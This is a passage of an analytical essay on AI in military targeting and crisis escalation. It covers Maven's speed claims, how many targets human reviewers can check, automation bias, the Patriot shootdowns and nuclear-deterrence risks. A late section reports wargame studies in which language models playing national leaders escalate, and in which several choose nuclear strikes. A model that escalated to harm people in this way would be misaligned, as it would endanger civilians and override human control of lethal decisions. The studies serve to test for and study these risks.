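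The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has a longer record of results with the Maven Smart System, from exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, said that AI had cut decision times from as much as five hours to one, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. By August 2024 the corps could pass a target digitally in under a minute, an officer named Cogbill told C4ISRNET. The exercises also save time by overlapping steps. In a recent one, a rocket-launcher unit received target data through Maven while practising rapid loading and deployment from a transport aircraft, according to the Department of War.

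*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. The corps did this in exercises, whereas the Iraq cell worked during a real war, so the comparison supports a large saving in labour, though perhaps not one of exactly 99 per cent.

| Claimed change | Who gave the figure | What it covers |
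|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes to 20 seconds | Army officials, in C4ISRNET | Data collection to the order to engage |
| 14 minutes to "seconds" | Speaker at CSIS | Seeing a target to rounds on it |
| Up to 5 hours to 1 hour | O'Callaghan, in Air & Space Forces Magazine | Decision-making in an exercise |
| To under 1 minute | Cogbill, in C4ISRNET | Passing a target digitally |
| More than 2,000 people to about 20 | Probasco | Staff of a targeting cell |
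| Hours or days to seconds | Admiral Cooper, in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Unspecified "processes" |

### The pace of the Iran war

According to Just Security, the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. The official totals are 2,000 targets in four days and 13,000 in 38. Together, these figures suggest that the pace fell to roughly 330 targets a day after the first day and stayed there for five weeks.

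In June 2026, on a panel recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said of the war's opening day that a thousand strikes a day leave about seventy seconds for each decision. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 gives nearly a minute and a half. More importantly, the calculation assumes that targets are reviewed one at a time and only on the day of the strike. Several teams can work at once, and planners had probably listed many of the first day's targets long before the war, with time to check them.

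The later weeks are more worrying, although the daily numbers were lower. The retired general Jack Shanahan said on the same panel that after about two weeks of any American war, the prepared target list runs low and commanders start asking for more. Staff then have to rely more on "dynamic" targets, which they discover during the fighting. A person, usually a three-star commander, normally approves these too, but Shanahan said approval could take less than ten minutes. He feared that pressure for more targets would turn it into rubber-stamping. Feldstein noted that the error rate in Iran is either classified or unmeasured.

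### What volume does to review

Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day without a break. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 14.4 minutes of one person's attention, enough to check the date of the image, look at a second source and ask who else is in the building. If it proposes 10,000, each gets 86 seconds. Keeping the review at 14.4 minutes would then take 200 reviewers, which would cancel much of the saving in staff. Having two people check every target independently would halve the time each could spend on it.

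Mistaken approvals can grow faster than the number of proposed targets, even when the software's accuracy does not change. If one proposed target in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have 14 minutes per target, they will mistakenly approve 20 of every 1,000 targets. If the number of targets rises to 10,000 and reviewers have only 86 seconds for each, they might catch 20 per cent of the errors and mistakenly approve 800 targets. That is forty times as many mistaken approvals from ten times as many proposals.

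Army leaders hope Maven will let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target, according to Probasco. Divided among 20 people, that allows each person 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who had to approve them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. Such speeds could be reasonable for a column of tanks in open desert, but the 20-second checks that officers described in Gaza concerned people, whose status is much harder to confirm.

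### Automation bias

More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to question the machine. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, since the 1990s. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65 per cent followed it, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

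Professionals can also act on false automated warnings. Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 that airline pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. All the pilots who saw it shut down the engine, and about two-thirds later remembered a confirming sign that had not been there. A military investigator who later asks an officer whether a second source agreed with the system may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

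In a 2007 study closer to military targeting, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 participants match weapons to targets in a simulated command post. Reliable software made their decisions faster. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors harmed their decisions more if it recommended what to do than if it only organised the information. A screen showing the recommendation "strike the bridging trucks" is thus riskier than one listing what the sensors found, and making the software more accurate may leave people less ready for its mistakes.

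Training can help, but a little may be worse than none. In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people with slight knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. If soldiers respond similarly, a short course could leave many of Maven's 100,000 users relying on it too much. But the participants were members of the public, and none of the four experiments involved officers in a working targeting cell.

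### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known wartime case involves the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile coming towards the battery. The jet's identification transmitter had probably failed, and the Patriot crew lacked communications equipment that would have given them more information. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

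Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt.

The Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, also blamed training that relied too heavily on routine drills and gave crews little practice in recognising when the system was wrong.

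Friendly flights also far outnumbered missiles, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties during the war while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If a system mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights still produce about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real missiles. The Patriots hit or probably hit all nine missiles, so switching off the automation would have weakened the defense against real attacks. A person did decide to fire on the Tornado, but the operator had one minute to decide and the screen mislabeled the aircraft, so human approval did not save the crew.

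### The case for delegating the decision

In 2019, Robert Work told the Center for Public Integrity that people are too slow when war moves at machine speed, and that "you've got to delegate to machines". He said machines would sometimes make mistakes, and the aim was to test them until commanders could trust them to do what their designers intended. He also expected AI to make weapons more precise and less likely to kill civilians, and said the weapons would attack only what people had told them to attack.

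That last assurance depends on how the machine identifies its target. Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguished two ways. Programmers can write a target's "signature" into the code, so people know in advance what the weapon will look for. Or they can have the software learn the signature from examples, in which case it acts on features nobody specified. Work's argument is much stronger for a weapon that homes on one type of radar than for software that has learned what a hostile brigade looks like.

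Rear Admiral David Hahn, then head of the Office of Naval Research, drew an analogy with a nuclear submarine, where machines stop the reactor's chain reaction because people are too slow, and people take over afterwards. This is a good argument for automatic defence, but it applies less well to automatic attack. Shutting down a reactor by mistake leaves it in a safe state and loses some electricity, while attacking by mistake makes the situation more dangerous.

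*AI Will Change War* (2021), a summary of a talk by John Allen and Amir Husain, goes further and predicts that if the United States falls behind in these technologies, it will decide and adapt more slowly than its opponents, be surprised more often and hit targets less accurately. This is plausible for drones and missiles already in flight. It is less convincing as a reason to remove the person from every decision, because the worked example has eleven minutes of other delay to reduce first, eight from the analysts and three that overlapping steps can save.

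### The case for human judgement

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its witnesses included Feldstein, a philosopher of military ethics, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. They told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A person also needs enough time and information to make a real choice, and the authority to refuse. The 2020 exercise met the formal requirement for approval by giving a person a thumbnail and a few seconds, so a rule that requires only approval would have allowed it.

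Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that a person should make the decision to fire, although he once made it wrongly himself. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, he had radio intercepts of an approaching enemy, snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit their own side, wounding two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have prevented this. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but in a street a child by the roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to judge which from context.

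He is right to distinguish open sky from a crowded street, and the distinction fits the base-rate arithmetic, since a street contains far more people who must not be attacked. His further claim, that AI "structurally cannot" replace human judgement in close combat, is harder to support with this case. A trained leader with several agreeing sources got the answer wrong, but that doesn't show how a machine would have done. Shanahan has complained that officials sometimes set a higher bar for machines than for humans, and wants each campaign followed by a comparison of people alone, machines alone and the two together. No such comparison for Iran is public. Until one is, the case for delegating ground attacks depends on promised accuracy that nobody outside the military can check, and the time saved is often small.

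American rules do not settle how much human approval is required. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions", but the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI, according to a report carried by ABC 17 News. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, Shanahan said, though it requires senior officials to review them before design and again before fielding. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that this phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the department's January AI strategy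 "apparently" already dropped the requirement.

Congress has trouble checking even whether a person always approves strikes. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he did not have that level of detail and was not looking for it. His committee's version of the annual defence bill would nevertheless extend the directive, which was written for weapons, to software that plans missions and selects targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That would include forecasting software.

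### Ways to make approval mean something

The simplest remedy is to propose fewer targets. A headquarters that wants 14 minutes of review per target and has 20 reviewers can cap the list at 1,000 a day. Shanahan questioned the value of boasting about a thousand targets when ten well-chosen ones might achieve the purpose of the war. A cap makes staff rank targets by importance before they review them. But some legitimate targets escape, and commanders under attack will want to lift the cap just when reviewers are most tired.

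Limits on time and area let a person decide in advance what a weapon may do alone, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended them for autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone may attack bridging vehicles on one stretch of the southern road. Six civilian lorries an hour use it, and the software mistakes one lorry in 20 for a target. In 20 minutes, the drone will encounter two lorries and make 0.1 mistaken attacks on average. In ten hours, it will encounter 60 and make three, if it has enough ammunition. These limits don't prevent attacks based on a wrong forecast, such as an attack on correctly identified bridging trucks whose brigade is going home.

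For five years, a House bill would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The exemption is sensible because missile defence leaves only seconds to decide. But a non-AI source is not always independent, since an analyst may rely on the same phone records as the software or may already have seen the software's label for the target. A useful rule would hide that label until the analyst has written down a separate judgement.

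Old information needs an expiry date, so that software can remove a moving truck from the list after ten minutes and a building after, say, 90 days, unless somebody checks it again. Warnings are weaker than removal because people can click past them, as commanders reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. The work is manageable, since a list of 20,000 buildings with a 90-day limit needs about 222 checks a day, which at 14.4 minutes each would occupy four or five of the 20 reviewers. Staff in a hurry could renew the dates without looking, so the system should require a new image or report before it restores an entry.

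An approval that depends on a forecast should expire if the forecast weakens. Suppose a second look puts the chance of a southern attack at 88 per cent, and an officer approves the strike on the bridging trucks at 02:10. The drones are due at 02:30, but a new report at 02:25 lowers the chance to 40 per cent. The approval should lapse unless the officer renews it before the drones arrive. If jamming has cut the link, the drones will need to have been instructed before launch to turn back when they lose contact. An enemy who learns of that instruction can protect the trucks by jamming the link.

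## Whether such systems make war more likely

Like the defender, the brigade's commander in the border example watches the border, perhaps with similar forecasting software, and has to guess whether the other side is about to strike. Each side's precautions can then look to the other like preparations for an attack.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other is afraid. Schelling asked whether this logic could make a small initial chance of attack between two rational players grow through a "multiplier" effect.

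The threshold for striking first, W / (W + L − F), shows how such systems could make war more likely. Suppose both sides face the losses in the earlier example, with L = 100, F = 40 and W = 60. Each then does better to strike if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 50 per cent. The same two governments, with the same aims, can therefore both wait or both strike, depending on whether they are confident that the other will wait or expect it to attack.

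Precautions by each side can raise the other's estimate of the chance of attack. Suppose each side puts the chance that the other will attack at 20 per cent, and each moves armed drones closer to the border as a precaution. Both sides' software has learned that such a move is three times as likely before an attack as in quiet times, so both estimates rise to 43 per cent. Both sides then bring up ammunition, which is also three times as likely before an attack, and the estimates rise again.

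| Precautions each side has seen | Estimated chance of attack | Above the 50% threshold (W = 60) | Above the 80% threshold (W = 240) |
|---|---:|---|---|
| None | 20% | No | No |
| Drones moved forward | 43% | No | No |
| Ammunition brought up | 69% | Yes | No |
| Reserves called up | 87% | Yes | Yes |

After two rounds, both sides have a reason to strike, although neither wanted a war. The software wrongly treats a reaction to its own side's moves as new evidence of hostile plans. A frightened but peaceful enemy would also move its drones forward. Suppose the software puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. If the chance of that move is 90 per cent before an attack and 80 per cent from a peaceful enemy who has just seen the defender's drones arrive, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 22 per cent. Forecasting software therefore needs a record of what its own side has done and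 what the enemy could see of it.

Better software doesn't remove the danger, because a frightened enemy may really attack. Schelling also considered warning systems that make mistakes, where each side's chance of attacking by mistake depends on the other's. In a simplified version, each side has a chance *a* of attacking because of its own errors, plus *k* times the other side's chance:

*p* = *a* + *kp*, so *p* = *a* / (1 − *k*).

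If *a* is 1 per cent and *k* is 0.5, each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent. If *k* rises to 0.9, the chance rises to 10 per cent, even though neither side makes more errors of its own. A system that strikes within minutes of a forecast raises *k* because it leaves less time to find out what the other side is doing.

The threshold also depends on how much a side gains by striking first. If drones could destroy so much of the enemy's force that F fell from 40 to 10, the threshold for W = 60 would fall from 50 to 40 per cent. If both sides hid and dispersed their forces so well that F rose to 90, the threshold would rise to 86 per cent. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by striking first. This is why Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, thought it so important that forces be able to survive an attack.

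### When the warning is wrong

The base-rate problem also applies to warnings of surprise attack. Such attacks are rare, so even a good system's alarms are usually false. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000, and the system catches 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. Over 1,000 days, it will on average give 0.95 correct warnings and 9.99 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

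An alarm alone could justify a strike at the 50 per cent threshold only if the system gave no more than one false alarm in about three years. At the 80 per cent threshold, the limit is about one in eleven and a half years. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by watching a border for a few months.

An attack is more likely in a crisis, which makes an alarm more credible. But crises also cause more false alarms, because both sides take precautions that look like preparations for an attack.

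| Situation | Daily chance of attack | False alarms on quiet days | Alarms that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| Crisis, same rate of false alarms | 1 in 20 | 1% | 83% |
| Crisis, precautions set off more alarms | 1 in 20 | 10% | 33% |

The best-known false alarm came just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a siren sounded in a Soviet bunker and the word "Launch" appeared on a duty officer's screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). Satellite data showed five American missiles, but the officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Programmers could have built Petrov's check into the software only if they had thought of it beforehand.

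CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that software would tend to err in the opposite direction, because wars are rare and a program trained on past events would rarely predict one. This is true of a well-calibrated forecast, but the people who set the alarm threshold may fear a missed attack much more than a false alarm, and can set it low enough that the alarm goes off often.

### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", in which opposing algorithms escalate a conflict before people can stop them. The name comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

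That afternoon, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. According to Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010), the disruption spread to other markets within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the losses at about $1 trillion, but prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, and they regained most of the fall the same afternoon.

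Each program followed its instructions, and their interaction caused the crash. The same could happen at the border. Suppose each side's system responds to any group of enemy drones by sending one and a half times as many. Ten drones bring out 15, then 22 or 23, and the tenth response is nearly 600. At 30 seconds per response, this takes five minutes, and faster systems would leave even less time for anyone to change the rule. If each side sent only 80 per cent as many drones as it saw, the exchange would die out.

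Drones give people more time to react than trading programs gave traders in 2010, because drones have to fly to the border and a side eventually runs out of them. Cyber attacks have few such limits, and Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous use of AI there, according to Rodriguez's summary of a recent interview with him. Fighting is also harder to stop than trading. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel bad trades afterwards, as several did in 2010, but no authority can halt two armies at once or undo a strike.

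### Retaliating against the wrong party

Software that retaliates automatically can hit the wrong country, as Snowden warned about MonsterMind. A third country, or even a small group, that learned what triggers the software could fake that evidence and start a war between two others. Schelling warned of this kind of "mischief-inspired" attack in 1960, when the likely means was a stray nuclear explosion.

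A government deciding whether to retaliate usually has time, unlike a ship under missile attack. Waiting four days to respond to a hacked radar does it little harm, and investigators can use the time to find out who was responsible. The military case for automating retaliation is therefore much weaker than the case for automating defence.

### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack. Many nuclear missiles are on lorries, submarines or trains so that an enemy can't find them all. A system that finds and tracks bridging trucks could also look for missile launchers. Davis considers this the most important way AI could affect deterrence, especially if missile defences could then stop the few missiles that survived.

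A country with many launchers would probably keep some after an attack. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, about five will survive on average, and the chance of losing all of them is only 0.6 per cent. A country with ten launchers would have a 60 per cent chance of losing them all. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, concluded from this kind of calculation that a low limit on missiles can make a surprise attack more tempting, which surprised many supporters of disarmament. The chances are not independent if one classifier recognises every launcher by the same feature, and the attacker may then find all of them or none.

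Fear of an attacker's system can be dangerous even if the system doesn't work. Experts at RAND workshops worried about what states would believe AI could do, as well as what it could actually do. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2018) describes the concern that better sensors and faster analysis could convince a country that its nuclear forces are vulnerable. The country might then keep its missiles ready to launch at the first warning, or let local commanders fire them. Both steps protect against a surprise attack but make an accidental launch more likely.

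A conventional attack can also accidentally threaten nuclear forces, because some radars, satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear units. If the defender's hackers shut down a radar to help drones reach the brigade, the enemy may lose part of its nuclear warning system and assume that a nuclear strike will follow. Davis points out that a cyber attack on nuclear command could make leaders feel they must use their weapons or lose them. CSIS is also concerned about the "dead hand", a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons if an attack destroyed the leadership. According to published accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

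Speed is also dangerous in a nuclear crisis. On 19 October 1962, three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Diplomats resolved the crisis nine days later. Davis uses this case to argue that slowing down can be the better strategy, and notes that current plans for AI battle systems include no information about diplomacy.

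### Using force when no soldiers are at risk

Leaders may use force more readily if they risk losing only machines. In the threshold formula, the harm from a mistaken attack, W, includes the deaths of one's own soldiers. If sending drones instead of soldiers reduced W from 240 to 60, the threshold would fall from 80 to 50 per cent, even if the enemy's behaviour and the quality of the forecast stayed the same. The Cipher Brief reports that 156 states backed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, partly out of concern that removing people would make conflict more likely.

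American drone strikes offer some support for this concern. From 2004 to 2018 the United States carried out about 400 strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with and where it had no large ground force. But nobody knows how many of those attacks it would have made without drones, using crewed aircraft or commandos instead. Also, the targets were armed groups that could do little to strike back. An enemy state with a tank brigade and missiles could retaliate by killing the defender's soldiers and civilians, even if the first attack put none of them at risk, so a rational leader would reduce W by much less.

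### Wargames with people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, draws on a wargame in which human players commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems in a conventional crisis. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. Increasing autonomy for this purpose is risky because it gives machines more control when a mistake would do the most damage. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

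RAND called the report exploratory. A single game can show one way a crisis could escalate, but not how often that would happen or whether the same players would have escalated without the machines.

CSIS tried to answer the second question with a randomised experiment in 2023. It recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to advise a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. Only one of the two groups knew how advanced the rival's AI was. In the first round, each player chose three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic responses. The rival then escalated according to a fixed script, from limited missile strikes on the ally to attacks on early-warning radars and bomber bases.

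The two groups' first-round choices showed no statistically significant difference, and more than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with only about 15 people in each group, a comparison would often miss a difference of less than 50 percentage points in a yes-or-no choice. The experiment also varied only what players knew about the rival's AI. The players all had time to think and made every decision themselves, so the experiment did not test what happens when machines act quickly on their own.

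The players' discussions are better evidence about reciprocal fear than their choices are. The players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but worried that the rival's automated warning system might wrongly classify the deployment as preparation for an attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run far more games with language models than with people. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play the leaders of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each leader could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten games with each of five models from 2023 in each of three situations, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

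All five models escalated at the start, even in the neutral situation, where nobody had attacked anyone. In that situation GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, and the models tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training that makes chatbots safer and more helpful, chose nuclear attacks in about 7 per cent of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any situation.

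These models are now obsolete, and the study matters mainly as the start of this line of research. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* partly repeated it, using one small model, Mistral 7B, in the neutral situation, and showed how much such results depend on the settings. When the researchers asked the model to think about ways to reduce risk before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random reduced the score by 48 per cent. These results are encouraging for careful users, but a careless change to the settings could undo the improvement.

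In Payne's 2026 simulations, described earlier, newer models played two leaders in a direct nuclear confrontation. The leaders chose their moves at the same time, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. Each nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86 per cent of games.

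In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. In one game of a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude recognised that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned attack, and de-escalated.

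The game's rules explain part of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. The briefings also described one of the leaders as a risk-taker. Because escalation could win the game, the results don't show that a model would also escalate when advising a government that mainly wants to avoid war.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to make one decision in each of 76 crises. The five options were to avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but to threaten it in 8 to 22 per cent.

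| Simulation | Models | Decisions | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, neutral situation | Four trained chatbots of 2023 | 14 days, 27 possible actions | 0 to 0.21% of actions |
| Rivera and colleagues, neutral situation | GPT-4-Base | 14 days, 27 possible actions | 7.08% of actions |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 40 turns against one rival | 95% of games |
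| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | One choice from five options | Under 2% of answers |

Game length explains part of the gap between the last two rows, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged nearly 16 turns, or about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the rules and the situations. Even a low rate per decision can therefore add up to a high risk if a system makes thousands of decisions during a crisis.

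The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of the escalation cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

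None of these numbers is an estimate of the chance of a real war. The simulated leaders had no real cities to lose, and a military system would combine a model with other software, secret data and human officers. But simulations can reveal failures that designers need to fix. If the exact system an army plans to use starts a nuclear war in one of 100 simulated crises, that is a strong reason not to connect it to weapons. A clean record is weaker evidence, because after 100 simulated crises without a nuclear attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

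### How prediction could prevent war

Better warning can also reduce fear. In the earlier example, a second look found no engineers at the river, which cut the estimated chance of attack from 62 to 17 per cent. Without that second look, the defender might have called up its reserves and frightened the enemy. CSIS argues that studies of AI and escalation often overlook this calming effect of information.

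A government that is known to predict attacks well may also deter them. In the earlier game, a northern attack was three times as likely to succeed if the reserve was in the wrong place, so an enemy who expects the defender to see the attack coming has much less reason to try. Prediction doesn't always deter an attack, however. Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022 even though the United States had publicly predicted the invasion in considerable detail.

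Robots can also be shot down without forcing leaders to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran destroyed a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said that Iran could also have shot down a crewed American plane nearby but chose not to. The lack of a crew may therefore have made it easier both for Iran to shoot and for Trump to hold back. This fits RAND's finding that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since attacking crewed forces carries a greater risk of war.

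Governments also want to control their own weapons. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiment on automation bias, argued in 2019 that armed forces have good reason to avoid weapons that might not do what commanders intend. Such weapons could start a war that their own government doesn't want. Horowitz's argument is strong in peacetime but weaker for a government that expects to lose if it waits. Giving up control can even help a government make threats. Payne cites a later study by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, which found that nuclear threats may be more credible if an automated system would carry them out.

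Davis adds that no country is likely to keep a large lead in military AI for long, and that rivals with similar capabilities can still deter one another. A slightly better chance of destroying an enemy's nuclear forces would still leave a risk of catastrophe that few leaders would accept.

Most of these benefits come from sensing, forecasting and using uncrewed vehicles, none of which requires a machine to attack on its own forecast. A defender can move its reserve, warn the enemy that it has noticed the bridges, or accept the loss of a drone while people still decide whether to strike. The case for prediction is therefore much stronger than the case for automatic attack. Prediction alone can still be destabilising if it lets one side find the other's nuclear weapons.

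### Hotlines, geographic limits and nuclear pledges

Schelling also proposed that enemies work together to reduce the risk of war. In an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called "military collaboration with potential enemies" a vast area that ordinary disarmament talks had ignored. Diplomats now call such steps confidence-building measures.

A hotline lets leaders explain an accident before the other side responds. The United States and Russia have had one since 1963, and the American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008. But a hotline only works if both sides use it, and China declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. In November 2025 Hegseth said that the two countries had agreed to set up military channels to keep incidents from escalating. No published agreement is known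 to cover how they would use those channels if an autonomous system made a mistake. A hotline is useful in a crisis that lasts hours, but a five-minute exchange between drone swarms is too short for one to help.

Geographic limits can provide some of the missing time, though they offer no protection against cyber attacks. If both sides kept armed drones 30 kilometres from the border, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would take 18 minutes to reach it. Each side could also use its own radar to check whether the other was complying. North and South Korea agreed in 2018 to no-fly zones along their border that covered drones, but both had abandoned the agreement by June 2024. At sea, the United States and China accept a voluntary 2014 code for unexpected encounters, which was written with crewed ships in mind. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New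 American Security and the Hoover Institution wanted Washington to take the lead on rules for uncrewed craft, even if China does not agree to them.

States have gone furthest on nuclear launch decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together in November 2024. These governments give up little by making the pledge, since few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine.

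| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Can the other side check compliance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | In place between the United States and both Russia and China | Yes, by calling | Too slow for exchanges between machines |
| Geographic limits | Voluntary code at sea; the Korean no-fly zones lapsed in 2024 | Yes, with radar and satellites | No effect on cyber attacks |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Statements by seven of nine nuclear-armed states | No, because the software is secret | Does not cover warnings and advice |

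A state can also limit its own systems without an agreement. According to Rodriguez, Scharre considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and recommends military circuit breakers instead. In the drone example, the defender could program its system to stop after sending 50 drones until an officer allowed more. The defender would then stop within about two and a half minutes, but an enemy without such a limit could keep sending drones. Commanders will accept a circuit breaker more readily if their forces can survive the pause.

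The nuclear pledges leave a larger gap, because software can still influence a decision that a person makes. A president may have only minutes to respond to a reported missile attack. If one program has assessed the warning and another has drawn up the options, the president is in the same position as the Patriot operator who had one minute to decide using a mislabelled screen.

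## Who is responsible when the system is wrong

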